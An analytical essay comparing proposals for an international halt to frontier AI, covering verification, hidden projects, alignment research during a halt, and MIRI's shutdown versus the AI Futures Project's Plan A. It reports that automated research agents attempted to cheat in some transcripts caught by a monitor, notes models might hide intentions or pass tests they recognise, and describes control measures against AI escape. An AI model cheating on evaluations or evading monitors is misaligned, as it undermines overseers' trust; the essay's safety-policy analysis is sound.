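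The model also assumes that a follower wins once it overtakes a stopped leader. But in the main example, a leader that stopped for the full 36 months would still reach the top of the scale first, because it would restart with far more compute. So the response window matters only if the follower could use a temporary lead, perhaps for a military or cyber attack.

The general argument relies on much weaker assumptions than the dates do. As long as a halt lets compute grow, inspections must improve every year just to keep the halt equally safe.

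### How far a hidden project could get

In *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could locate about 98.5% of existing AI chips. It calculates that a secret military project using the remaining 1.5% would need "somewhere north of a decade" to produce an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage.

Both numbers are modelling estimates that nobody has been able to test. Outsiders know much less about where the chips are today. The public dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputers. Governments that could demand sales records from the few companies that make the chips would do far better. They might account for 98.5% of the chips or only 90%, and the lower figure would leave almost seven times as many unaccounted for.

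The decade also depends on algorithms. A project with 1.5% of a country's chips has about one sixty-seventh of the total. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year and the project could use every improvement, it would make up that factor in less than four years. The safety margin would last longer only if algorithmic progress slowed a great deal. This is one reason the AI Futures Project's Plan A holds back software while compute grows. Regulators can keep chips in monitored buildings, but algorithms are harder to control because anyone can copy them.

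Some readers doubted that regulators could control algorithmic progress. In one reader's scenario, an Indian company publishes a harmless-looking paper on making its model more pleasant to use, and academics notice that the model also seems smarter. By the time an understaffed American agency contacts its Indian counterpart about it, companies elsewhere have copied the method, and no president wants a diplomatic crisis over it. The reader thought this kind of regulation could slow algorithmic progress by a factor of two at most. If a threefold rate of improvement were halved on a logarithmic scale, the hidden project would close its gap in under eight years.

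### Ways to make a halt last longer

**Freezing chip production.** In Gan's model, the response window shrinks only because compute grows. If the number of chips stopped growing, the follower would always need at least 12 months to catch up, and the agreement in the main example could continue. A freeze is also practical to inspect, because so few factories make advanced chips. One reader of the AI Futures Project's scenario preferred a plan that heavily restricted the supply of compute and placed less emphasis on algorithms, and guessed that in many cases this alone would provide 15 to 30 years.

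The main objection is that a freeze, like a fixed compute ceiling, would weaken as algorithms improved. It would also make hidden chips more important. A secret cluster falls further behind monitored data centres as they grow, but if they stopped growing, its share of the world's compute would stay the same, or rise as monitored chips wore out.

**Dismantling the supply chain.** Another reader suggested destroying many of the existing chips, along with the factories and their equipment, and dispersing the engineers. If the agreement then collapsed, the reader expected countries to need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train cutting-edge systems again, which would be long enough to negotiate a new agreement. This is the most direct answer to the risk of collapse, because it would make any renewed race slower than the one before the halt.

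Someone who appears to be one of the scenario's authors replied that dismantling might be as good as Plan A or better, but that hidden projects would be a problem. A secret cluster of 100,000 chips would matter little in a world full of monitored data centres, but it might be the most powerful computer anywhere in a world that had given up advanced chips. Its owners could spend a decade improving their algorithms while diplomats argued about how to restart AI development safely.

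The reader thought governments frightened enough to blow up their own factories wouldn't attempt a secret project. The reader also put the chance of spies finding such a project at over 70% and pointed out that chips tend to fail after about five years of use. Someone else answered that fear doesn't remove the incentive to cheat. Two frightened governments would agree on a stricter limit, but each could still gain by secretly exceeding it. Both may be right, since a government can fear superintelligence in general and fear its rival's more.

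**Restricting what researchers may publish.** The reader who feared a new method wanted secrecy rules like those for nuclear weapons, with Chinese and American officials constantly present in each other's laboratories. The AI Futures Project instead favours full openness about research, partly so that outsiders can judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that under the secrecy rules both governments would learn of any very efficient method, and each could then use it in secret and suspect the other of doing the same. Secrecy could keep such a method from terrorists and small companies for a while, but not from the two countries most able to use it.

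**Cheaper verification.** Gan's results are a strong reason to invest in inspection methods before a halt begins. Halving the cost of monitoring makes the agreement in his main example last much longer and might even allow a halt between near equals. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need 4.4 months to catch up, which is too short for a halt to hold at the original monitoring cost but long enough at half that cost.

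*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that countries could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement very soon if necessary, provided they accepted intrusive physical inspections. Most of the less intrusive methods would take years to develop. Repeating a data centre's declared computations, for example, would require a computing facility that both sides trusted not to leak secrets. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at training one model across many sites. Against a well-funded government, they think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

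Better inspections also have limits, because a standard that is strict enough at the start of a halt can be too slow within a year. In Gan's example, the follower initially needs 12 months to overtake the leader, so inspectors who promise to find any secret advance within ten months would find it in time. A year later the follower needs only 8.61 months, and the same inspectors could find the advance after the follower had already overtaken the leader.

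The main drawback of inspections may be the security risk rather than the expense. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020), who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can also expose a country to attack. A list of every large data centre, for example, would help inspectors but would also help an attacker choose targets. Gan's monitoring cost leaves out this risk, so some governments might reject even a very cheap inspection system.

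## What the time would be used for

If a halt to frontier AI development lasted a decade or more, people could use the time for alignment research, raising human intelligence, or preparing laws and institutions for more powerful AI. But alignment research may need the models that a halt would forbid.

### Alignment research with existing models

Nora Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that a pause would interrupt the trial and error in alignment research. Engineers rarely get a complex system right at the first attempt, so they build it, see how it misbehaves and correct it. Alignment researchers do the same with each generation of models. A pause, she argued, would confine them to GPT-4 and weaker models, which she thought they could already align pretty well.

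Belrose's evidence was the period before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose system to study. They wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran a few toy experiments. She thought this work had done very little to help align later models and had spread some mistaken ideas. She expected a pause to bring another "winter", in which plausible but false speculation would become orthodoxy because no experiment could refute it. She also expected governments to slow safety research by vetting it in case it made AI more capable.

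Some supporters of a halt accept that alignment research would need to be vetted. In *Comments on Manheim's “What's in a Pause?”* (2023), Rob Bensinger of MIRI favoured pursuing the most promising alignment research for now, but thought that in the long run someone would have to ask how much each line of research also advanced AI's capabilities.

David Manheim replied that Belrose had assumed a temporary pause in some countries. Manheim wanted a stopgap until international rules were in place that would let developers build larger models once they had shown them to be safe. He also doubted that alignment research needed larger models. Another reader guessed that GPT-4 alone could provide material for hundreds of doctoral theses, or about five years of work. Interpretability researchers, who study how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour, were still struggling with models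 the size of GPT-2, which was released in 2019.

The comparison with the years before 2020 is also weaker than it looks, because very few people worked on alignment then and they didn't know what kind of AI to prepare for. Belrose conceded that she didn't literally expect a return to pure theory, only considerably worse research. It is hard to say how much worse, but one interpretability researcher in the discussion valued a year of current progress above ten years of research from before 2018.

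Even a ratio of ten to one wouldn't prove that a halt sets alignment back. If development later resumed at its old pace, researchers would still get all the years with improving models that they would have had anyway, and the halt would be extra. They lose only if overhang makes progress faster afterward, leaving them less time with each new model. Let *t* be the length of the halt, *q* the value of a year of research during it compared with a year alongside improving models, and *L* the time lost afterward. The halt helps alignment research if

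*q* × *t* > *L*.

In Gan's model of two countries, a 12-month halt shortens the leader's later development from 18 months to about 11, so *L* is seven months and *q* has to exceed 0.58 for the halt to help alignment research. After a 24-month halt, *L* is 11.5 months and *q* has to exceed 0.48. If Belrose is right and *q* is nearer 0.1, both halts do more harm than good to alignment research. Gan gets a better result because he assumes that safety research done during a halt reduces the danger at every later level of capability, an assumption Belrose doubts. If governments also froze chip production, *L* would be much smaller, and even mediocre research would be a gain.

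### What automated researchers can do

Since 2023, AI models have become good enough to do some alignment research themselves. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduces failures such as sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) with little human help. A month later, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents did better than human researchers.

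During a halt, researchers can study how people might supervise AI smarter than they are, a field that Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Wen et al., 2026) calls "scalable oversight". They can test a version of the problem by having a weak model stand in for the humans. The paper also reports that the field has far more exciting ideas than people to pursue them. If so, today's agents could get through a lot of work during a halt that left them running.

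The most thorough test, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), covered ten failures that existing tests can measure, including deception, power seeking and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small model on a single chip, received a score from a separate program, and then tried again. The agents could not copy good behaviour from a stronger model or see the test questions.

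The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. For example, a method that raised the rate of honest answers from 60% to 90% would close 75% of the gap. They combined the scores from several tests so that a method earned nothing if it failed to improve the result on even one, and they rejected methods that made the model measurably worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

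The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test the agents did not know about, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. But the humans had at most eight hours and couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winner was the best of about 150 attempts. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. The human figure is an average over six people, though, and the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. The agents' cost advantage is clearer, at roughly $4 an hour compared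 with $150 for a researcher.

In another experiment directly relevant to a halt, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released, which was trained with the company's own, far more elaborate procedure.

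Governments could easily permit work like this. Half an hour on one such chip uses at most about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a two-thousandth of the threshold at which MIRI's draft agreement would require permission. The draft's limits on research are a bigger obstacle, because the agents search for better training methods, and officials would have to decide whether a method that makes a model more honest might also make it more capable.

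The results partly support both sides of the 2023 debate. Belrose's critics were right that researchers could do a lot without waiting for stronger models. But if developers had stopped at GPT-4, nobody would have had agents that could do this research. A halt in late 2026 would leave alignment researchers much better equipped than one in 2023, and by the same reasoning a halt in 2028 might be better still, provided nobody built something dangerous first. This is also the main argument for a conditional pause.

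### What existing models cannot settle

Researchers already knew how to measure all ten failures in the August study. Chen and colleagues contrast them with problems such as getting a model to reveal what it knows, where no objective test exists and fallible people have to judge the answer. An automated researcher could make mistakes or cheat on such problems without anyone noticing. In the study, a monitoring model found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. Anthropic thinks it caught most of them because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such intentions in its written reasoning, which future models may not do.

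Anthropic also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. A system that recognised it was being tested could pass every test. The evidence is weaker for failures that researchers can't see, which are the ones that people who fear superintelligence mostly worry about.

| Research | What existing models allow | What needs stronger models |
|---|---|---|
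| Fixing measurable failures | Quick progress, in about two days per failure in the August study | Finding out whether the fixes work on much more capable systems |
| Interpretability | Years of work | Finding out whether the same methods can read a more capable system |
| Supervising stronger models | Experiments in which a weak model stands in for people | Real attempts by people to supervise something smarter than they are |
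| Theory | Work that needs no frontier model, on no known timetable | Checking the theory against the systems that developers end up building |
| Failures that appear only at higher capability | Deliberate imitations | Seeing the real thing |

Researchers could use the time to practice predicting how well their methods will work on stronger models. They could develop a method using only old, weak models, predict how it would perform on the strongest existing one, and then test it. If these predictions kept failing, nobody should trust similar predictions about the next model. Success would be encouraging but not conclusive, since the next model might be the first that could deceive them.

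In *We're not ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote that nobody could put a timeline on the necessary breakthroughs and that "even decades might or might not be enough". Carlsmith thinks human alignment researchers are too few and too slow, but notes that automated ones would also need time. Supporters of a full shutdown and supporters of slow progress disagree mainly about whether a treaty should let developers build stronger AI for this purpose.

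### Human intelligence enhancement

Researchers at MIRI would rather rely on smarter people than on smarter AI. There are two main genetic ways to make people smarter. Doctors could edit the brain cells of living adults, or use germline engineering, which changes embryos, eggs or sperm so that the resulting child carries the changes in every cell.

Editing adults' genes to raise intelligence would be much faster, if it worked, because nobody would have to wait for children to grow up. *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible*, a widely read proposal from 2023, raised hopes for it. According to a summary of the proposal in the discussion *Significantly enhancing adult intelligence with gene editing*, about 20,000 genes affect intelligence, and scientists could identify perhaps 500 of them. One critic thought that getting the editing tools into enough brain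 cells would take methods at least 100 to 1,000 times as efficient as those available.

One of the proposal's authors, who writes as kman, has since withdrawn much of it. In 2026 kman called the post "very overly optimistic" and said the idea couldn't work without big breakthroughs in both editing and delivery. Kman expects adult enhancement to be a lot harder than germline engineering, but still thinks it is worth pursuing and is starting an organisation to map out possible methods.

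Gene editing is still far from being able to raise human intelligence. The first person to receive a personalised gene-editing treatment was a baby called KJ, whose case was published in a journal in May 2025, according to Harvard University's *New research* (2025). The treatment corrected a single-letter mutation that had stopped his liver from removing ammonia. Raising intelligence would probably take hundreds of edits in the brain, which is much harder to reach than the liver. An adult's brain has also finished most of its development, so even perfect edits might come too late to do much.

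Kman thinks germline engineering is quite likely to work within the next couple of decades. Another proponent considers a first-generation gain of two standard deviations (30 IQ points) very likely and a gain of three to six (45 to 90 points) pretty likely. This proponent is mainly unsure whether the effects of so many genes keep adding up or begin to level off. These forecasts come from enthusiasts, and nobody has tested them on people.

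In June 2026, Dattaro reported in *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* that American scientists had edited embryos with a more precise technique than before, though not for use in pregnancies. The US government does not fund such research, and its drug regulator is currently very unlikely to approve a treatment.

If the method is ready in 10 to 20 years and the enhanced children take about 25 years to grow up and become researchers, the first of them would start work 35 to 45 years from now. A halt has a 45% chance of lasting 40 years if its risk of collapse is 2% a year, and a 13% chance if the risk is 5% a year.

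The smaller predicted gain, two standard deviations, might also add less than it seems to. It would take an average child to an IQ of 130, and more than 150 million people are already above that. Persuading a few thousand of them to work on alignment would take much less than 40 years. Enhancement would make a real difference if it produced many people more capable than today's best researchers, but that part of the forecast is less certain.

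None of this work needs frontier AI, and governments could fund it with or without a halt. It makes most sense as insurance in case alignment research stalls. One defender of Plan A similarly sees it as a fallback if people can't safely get useful work out of more capable AI.

### Institutions and society

David Krueger is more interested in what society could do with the time. He wants a reckoning with how humanity came so close to disaster, and new ways of setting the pace and direction of AI so that competition doesn't set them. He also proposes a "bill of rights" for the information age, which would let people:

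- talk to a human being when dealing with a large organisation, and appeal important decisions to one;
- refuse to create an account where none is necessary;
- avoid manipulative technology, including AI trained to influence them;
- stop others from using AI to impersonate them;
- withhold their data from AI companies or get paid for it.

Legislatures could pass most of these rights now, and Krueger describes many of the problems as a backlog from before AI. A halt would help mainly by keeping the technology from changing while lawmakers caught up. The EU took more than six years to go from proposing its general data protection law in 2012 to enforcing it in 2018, and AI models have changed drastically in less time. But the rights would do little to make superintelligence safer, because a company could give every customer a human to talk to and still lose control of its next model.

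A halt might also make it easier for governments to prepare for unemployment. Businesses would keep finding uses for existing AI for years, so governments could see which jobs disappeared and try out retraining or income support before more capable AI arrived. They would learn less about what happens when AI can do nearly every job. Voters might lose interest in expensive preparations once the halt had removed the immediate threat.

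Some defences against misuse would take years to build however AI developed. Countries could, for example, stockpile protective equipment against engineered pandemics and fix the software that runs power grids and hospitals. Karnofsky's list of protective measures includes information security, which could take years to build up and would make dangerous models harder for thieves or spies to copy. All of this can proceed without stronger AI, and much of it would be worth doing anyway.

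Concentrated power is the hardest of these problems to prepare for during a halt, because enforcing the halt would give governments new powers. But if legislatures and courts learned to supervise the inspectors, they would have some practice before they had to supervise whoever controlled a superintelligence.

Krueger sees the core of the AI race as poor collective decision-making and people's failure to reach a shared understanding of events. Better institutions would help with almost everything else a halt is for, including deciding how to end it. But rival governments would already need unusually good collective decision-making to agree on a halt and maintain it. The work also has no natural end, which is a problem for the pause Astral Codex Ten describes, one that lasts until people have completed their social and political preparations.

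### What ten more years would be worth

Most of the disagreement about the purpose of a pause comes down to how much extra time would raise the chance that people solve alignment before anyone builds superintelligence. Nobody knows the answer, but two hypothetical curves show how much it matters. Both start at 30% with no extra time and level off near 85%.

On the early curve, researchers already have the right tools and mostly need time to apply them, so each year helps less than the one before:

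*P*(*t*) = 30% + 55% × (1 − *e*^(−*t*/5))

On the late curve, progress waits for something slow, such as a new theory or a generation of enhanced researchers:

*P*(*t*) = 30% + 55% / (1 + *e*^(−(*t* − 30)/4))

| Years gained | Early curve | Late curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 65% | 30% |
| 10 | 78% | 30% |
| 20 | 84% | 34% |
| 30 | 85% | 58% |
| 40 | 85% | 81% |

The early curve rises 48 percentage points in the first ten years, while the late curve rises less than one. Between years 30 and 40, the early curve is flat and the late curve rises another 23 points.

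The best length for a halt therefore depends on the curve, and also on how stable the halt is. Suppose it has a 2% yearly risk of collapse, and that a collapse at any point leaves only a 20% chance of success:

| | Early curve | Late curve |
|---|---|---|
| No halt | 30% | 30% |
| 10-year halt | 67% | 28% |
| 40-year halt | 49% | 47% |

On the late curve, a ten-year halt is slightly worse than none, because it adds a risk of collapse and gains almost nothing, while a 40-year halt is considerably better. On the early curve, the ten-year halt is much better than the 40-year one. If the two curves are equally likely, the two lengths are almost equally good, and each gives about a 48% chance. A halt that people could extend after ten years would be better than either, as long as they could tell by then which curve they were on.

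Real curves would also depend on money, talent, compute for experiments and more capable AI assistants, all of which could make the curve rise sooner. Belrose in effect argues that a halt flattens the curve by taking away the models that researchers learn from. In MIRI's view, it may rise late. The August 2026 study suggests an early rise for failures that people can measure, but provides little evidence about other failures.

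No published survey seems to estimate this curve. Researchers have asked AI experts how likely a catastrophe is, which gives at most a single point on it. The same defender of Plan A called the curve "the thing that matters here" and said the group was trying to survey the thinkers it most respected about it. The defender expected a substantial gain from having years or decades instead of no time. Even a rough result would be useful, though the answers may be close to the group's own opinion because it is choosing whom to ask.

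## Full shutdown compared with slow, supervised progress

How soon researchers solve alignment may depend on whether a halt lets them use stronger AI. MIRI's draft agreement would forbid this, while the AI Futures Project would allow it under close supervision. The project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, released in July 2026, is the fullest attempt so far to answer "then what?" before a halt begins. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the scenario, according to the forum discussion *AI 2040 Plan A thread*.

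The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. Scott Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the United States makes only good decisions in it, while other countries act as the authors think they really would, including by cheating when that benefits them. On its blog, the AI Futures Project calls the plan "the least bad plan we currently know of". According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Kokotajlo, it would replace a breakneck race with roughly a decade of slower, more open development. People would use that time to solve alignment, spread AI's benefits and keep a few people from gaining unprecedented power.

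### From a deal in 2029 to superintelligence in 2040

In the scenario, companies would build superintelligence in 2030 if governments did nothing. By 2029 a series of alarming AI systems has convinced the US government that events are out of its control, but it fears that China would take the lead if American companies slowed down alone. It proposes joint rules, and China accepts. Each country declares where its chips are and moves them to licensed data centres that the other's auditors can inspect. Auditors also watch the chip factories. Alexander thinks the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to get ready.

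For about the first year of the deal, nobody anywhere trains a new model, though data centres can keep running finished ones. Negotiators use that time to agree on how training may resume.

The proposed answer is "total research transparency", which requires every frontier company to publish its algorithms and give others access to its models. The proposal does not require companies to publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It advises against doing so because a secret project could use the weights to start an intelligence explosion, and terrorists could strip out a model's safeguards and get help with biological weapons. Publishing algorithms lets people everywhere spot a dangerous idea early. It also gives companies less reason to pay for new ideas, since rivals can copy them at once. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a sympathetic account, describes this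 openness as the main way countries would decide what to regulate.

From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models in the monitored data centres. A ceiling limits how capable the models may be, and the two countries raise it together at the same rate. Anyone in the world can use the models. Other countries have little say in the rules, but they get data centres, access to the AI and a share of the wealth it produces.

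The ceiling stops rising around 2035, with AI at about the level of the most brilliant people. The authors have good reason to stop there, because they forecast that, by default, AI would go from outperforming top experts to superintelligence in only two months.

At this stage, safety depends mainly on what researchers call control: keeping AI systems from doing serious harm even if they try to. Connections out of the data centres are so slow that copying a model's weights over the network would take decades, and guards search everyone who enters or leaves for storage devices. AI systems from other companies and countries monitor everything the models do and report anything suspicious to people. Researchers keep the models' written reasoning readable. They also train some models to misbehave, under strict conditions, to test whether such models could escape.

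Millions or even billions of these AIs then work on alignment. They may not be trustworthy, so researchers first try to get enough honest work out of them to make them more trustworthy before relying on them for the hardest problems. Around 2040, once people are very certain that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs final authority over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while presidents and party leaders still decide ordinary policy.

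Superintelligence follows soon afterward in the scenario, but Alexander says this is for the sake of the story. If the aligned AIs thought they needed until 2100 to be sure, he would give them until 2100. The authors also told him they would recommend going slower or faster if the evidence in the 2030s called for it, so the 2040 date is more an illustration than a deadline.

This progress is slow only compared with an intelligence explosion. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that just 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. A "citizen's dividend" would support the rest, starting at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reaching $1.6 million two years later.

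### Why the authors don't choose a shutdown

The authors call full shutdown Plan S. Governments would shut down frontier development and keep it shut down, without building stronger AI to help with alignment. The authors take this option seriously, and one of them apparently said in the discussion of their announcement that it "might even be better than Plan A". They prefer Plan A for three main reasons.

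Treaties end, and those who prefer slow, supervised progress would rather have finished the alignment work by then. Secret projects also get further the longer a treaty lasts. If the race restarts after decades, tensions between the great powers might be higher, and better technology might let a university's computers train a dangerous system. Alexander thinks no agreement between distrustful countries could work at that point, because anyone could be hiding a few machines.

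The team's estimates for secret projects are shaky. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that team members had different intuitions about such projects and remain substantially uncertain.

According to the paper, people should prefer Plan S if they think the deal is stable and that stronger AIs early in the deal would either help little with safety or be too dangerous to build. They should prefer Plan A if they think the deal is unstable and that stronger AIs would be both helpful and safe.

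A simple model shows how the two parts of the test interact. Suppose that stronger AIs shorten the alignment work by *n* years, but that building and using them adds a chance *r* of catastrophe. Suppose also that the agreement has the same chance *p* of collapsing each year under either plan, and that every collapse ends in disaster. If the work takes *T* years with stronger AIs, Plan A succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T* × (1 − *r*) and Plan S with probability (1 − *p*)^(*T* + *n*). Plan A is better if

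*r* < 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The table gives the largest added risk at which Plan A is still the better choice:

| Yearly chance of collapse | Stronger AIs save 5 years | Stronger AIs save 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| 2% | 9.6% | 33% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% |

Someone who thinks AI will never do the hard parts of alignment should set *n* close to zero, which makes almost any added risk count against Plan A. If they instead expect AI to replace decades of human work, they can accept a lot of risk. Every collapse is equally bad in the model, which somewhat favors Plan A because its collapse would leave far more chips for the race that followed.

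Applying the test to their own views, the authors think a well-run Plan A would probably prevent AI from escaping human control, while a well-run Plan S might plausibly collapse within a decade or so. But Plan A also needs a deal that lasts from 2029 to 2040. If a shutdown had a 50% chance of collapsing within ten years and Plan A's deal were only as stable, the deal would have a 47% chance of lasting until 2040. The authors' preference for Plan A therefore depends on its deal being more stable than a shutdown, or on getting most of the useful work done early.

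The deal might become more stable over time. Governments that share in enormous growth have something to lose by leaving, and the scenario includes AI lie detectors that make cheating hard to hide. However, the review *Plan A by AI 2040* points out that AI will be weak at enforcement when the deal has to start, and much stronger only later.

The two plans are also more alike than their names suggest. In the best versions of Plan S, according to the paper, the deal is temporary. Governments would stop making frontier AI more capable, spend several years planning a safe and widely beneficial way forward, and then resume. This resembles Krueger's approach of stopping first and planning later, except that it assumes development will restart.

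### The case for shutting down

Raymond Arnold, who writes on the forum LessWrong, favours a shutdown over a "global controlled takeoff", the general idea behind Plan A, though he thinks both are much better than carrying on as now. Both require governments to gather the world's AI chips in places that inspectors can watch. That would be a huge political achievement, and world leaders would only attempt it if they already took the danger very seriously. Arnold doesn't see why stopping would then be so much harder than continuing slowly.

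Slow progress is also more complicated. Officials have to judge which training runs are safe, or at least safer, and keep doing so as the technology changes. Companies will lobby them, and Arnold fears a bureaucracy that knows little about AI and uses its power to hand out favours. A shutdown needs only a rule against large training runs. He thinks governments and the public could agree on "everyone just stop" more easily than on a promise to go slowly and solve alignment along the way.

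Arnold's argument about incentives applies even if the officials are competent. A company that expects to release its next model soon has a strong reason to decide that the safety evidence is good enough. The evidence will often be ambiguous, and some of the hardest work may be conceptual work that experiments won't settle. People under commercial pressure are badly placed to judge how much of that work remains. He accepts that slow progress could remove this pressure too, if a trusted outside body decided on each training run and could enforce its decisions.

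Arnold's point about simplicity holds for chips but much less for research. A lasting shutdown also has to restrict some research, as MIRI's draft does, and officials must then decide again what is dangerous. Arnold acknowledges this, but points out that officials would at least have a clear rule for large training runs.

Others answered that if a shutdown ended suddenly, AI capabilities could rise very rapidly, with little safety work done on strong systems, whereas a controlled takeoff slows the whole rise. One reader doubted that leaders would hold back at all, because many are old and might accept a 20% risk of disaster for an AI that extended their lives. Another thought most people would refuse even a 5% risk to their children. If the first reader is right about leaders, both plans are at risk, since Plan A also requires them to wait until 2040.

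A shutdown could appeal to people who don't want the future Plan A aims for. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted to stop general-purpose AI soon, keep narrow tools for purposes such as drug discovery, and let the AI capabilities of 2026 spread through the economy over 50 to 100 years. The reader doubted that even $1 million a year per person would make up for the social problems of a world where most people could not find work. Plan A chooses its intended future in advance, so anyone who dislikes that future has a reason to oppose the plan from the start.

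### Which plan has the better exit

In a discussion of MIRI's draft agreement, a supporter of a shutdown disputed the claim that the draft lacks an exit plan. The draft sets up an international body that can change the rules, and it can let development resume once researchers produce credible safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The supporter thought any more specific plan would be "pretty fake", because people who know more should make the decision later.

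A defender of Plan A replied that once this body began approving new models, the world would be following something like Plan A anyway. The defender argued that the real fault in MIRI's draft is that it slows research on making current kinds of AI safe, so a convincing safety case might take much longer to produce or might never come. The defender also said that the group had repeatedly war-gamed such agreements, and that the agreements often broke down.

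The shutdown supporter then asked how the plans differed. MIRI also wants superintelligence eventually, and a government that had stopped development for 30 years could still choose to proceed slowly and carefully afterward. Once governments have the race under control, the two plans differ only in what to do over the next few years.

The supporter is right that neither plan specifies exactly when to restart, but Plan A includes more detail on how officials would get the evidence to decide. Researchers would gradually learn whether control works by using systems a little stronger than the ones they already understood. Under a strict shutdown, they would have to judge the next generation mostly from the last one. This advantage disappears if the systems capable of producing useful evidence are already too dangerous to control.

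One sceptic in the discussion of the announcement doubted that people could live alongside millions of human-level AIs for ten years and still have a choice about handing over power. A defender replied that the scenario makes two separate assumptions. The first is that control will work until AIs reach roughly the level of top experts. If it fails sooner, the defender said, governments should pause at whatever lower level is still safe. The second is that researchers can then solve alignment within a couple of years, and if they need longer, the scenario should stretch over more years. The sceptic answered that control might already have become impossible with the first models trained to reason at length.

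The defender's answers make Plan A flexible, but they also bring it closer to Plan S. If control works only for today's models, following Plan A properly means stopping now. The defender in the other exchange would even fall back on enhancing human intelligence if controlled AI turned out not to help. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the empirical question of how capable an AI system can be before people lose control of it.

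### Destroying the data centres if the deal fails

Plan A lets compute grow throughout the deal, which is why Forethought worried about how fast an intelligence explosion would be if the deal broke down. Plan A's answer is that the chips should be destroyed if that happens. In the scenario, China builds its new data centres in Canada and America builds its new ones in Mongolia, where the rival country could easily seize them. If the deal collapses, American and Canadian forces move to take the Chinese data centres, and China destroys its chips before they arrive. The reverse happens in Mongolia. Plan A calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

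Plan A needs a country to be willing to destroy its rival's data centres when the rival cheats. Tom Davidson, who wrote the critique for Forethought, thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons implies that neither country would do this. In nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because the other would retaliate. Likewise, a country that destroyed its rival's data centres would lose its own.

Suppose the United States cheats and pulls ahead. China could trigger the destruction of the data centres, or it could keep its own and race. Triggering the destruction would immediately cost both economies an enormous amount, and it would not level the race, because the Americans could back up their weights and algorithms beforehand. Davidson expects racing to look better to China. If American leaders expect that too, the threat won't deter them from cheating.

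*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, another critique, raises almost the opposite worry, that someone would trigger the destruction for the wrong reason. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, China could gain by destroying both countries' data centres. An unstable president might do so on impulse. A government might also have only a panel of disagreeing experts to help it judge whether a rival had begun a dangerous intelligence explosion, whereas radar can detect incoming missiles.

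Both worries are reasonable. A clear trigger agreed beforehand, such as a large number of chips found outside the licensed sites, would make it harder for governments to ignore a violation or to invent one. Such a trigger would be less useful against a secret advance in algorithms, which doesn't require a new facility.

In a supplement to the scenario, Thomas Larsen argues that building more data centres makes sense only if growing quickly brings large benefits and both the inspections and the threat to destroy the chips are reliable. Davidson disputes that the threat is reliable. If he is right, there is good reason by Larsen's own standard to limit compute.

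### How governments would settle disputes

In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which would let a model keep learning after its release. The technique would be worth a fortune, but it would undermine safety cases that rely on tests done before release. Because research is public, people around the world notice. Chinese regulators think the technique is fine, and American regulators want to ban it. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries.

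*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* treats this as a sign that half of the deal is missing. The proposal covers in detail how the two countries could see and destroy each other's computers, but hardly covers how they would decide what to allow. International agreements normally give countries a way to settle disputes other than by comparing strength, as the World Trade Organization's procedures are supposed to do. Without such a process, leaders would be reluctant to put much of their economy at a rival's mercy. The critique also doubts that hard bargaining would reliably produce safe decisions.

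A co-author of the plan replied in the comments that the team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better proposal, but that even without one, openness and the threat of destruction would be an improvement on the present. The critic was not convinced, arguing that leaders may see an AI takeover as a vague danger, while the power a rival would gain over their economy is definite.

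MIRI's draft has a procedure, but it could deadlock just as easily because the United States and China would each have a veto. In a deadlock under a shutdown, training above the limits remains forbidden until the countries agree to permit it. Plan A's ceiling also can't rise without agreement, but a new research method stays legal until they agree to ban it. A slow or hostile negotiation therefore does more damage to Plan A, because companies can keep developing the method during the talks.

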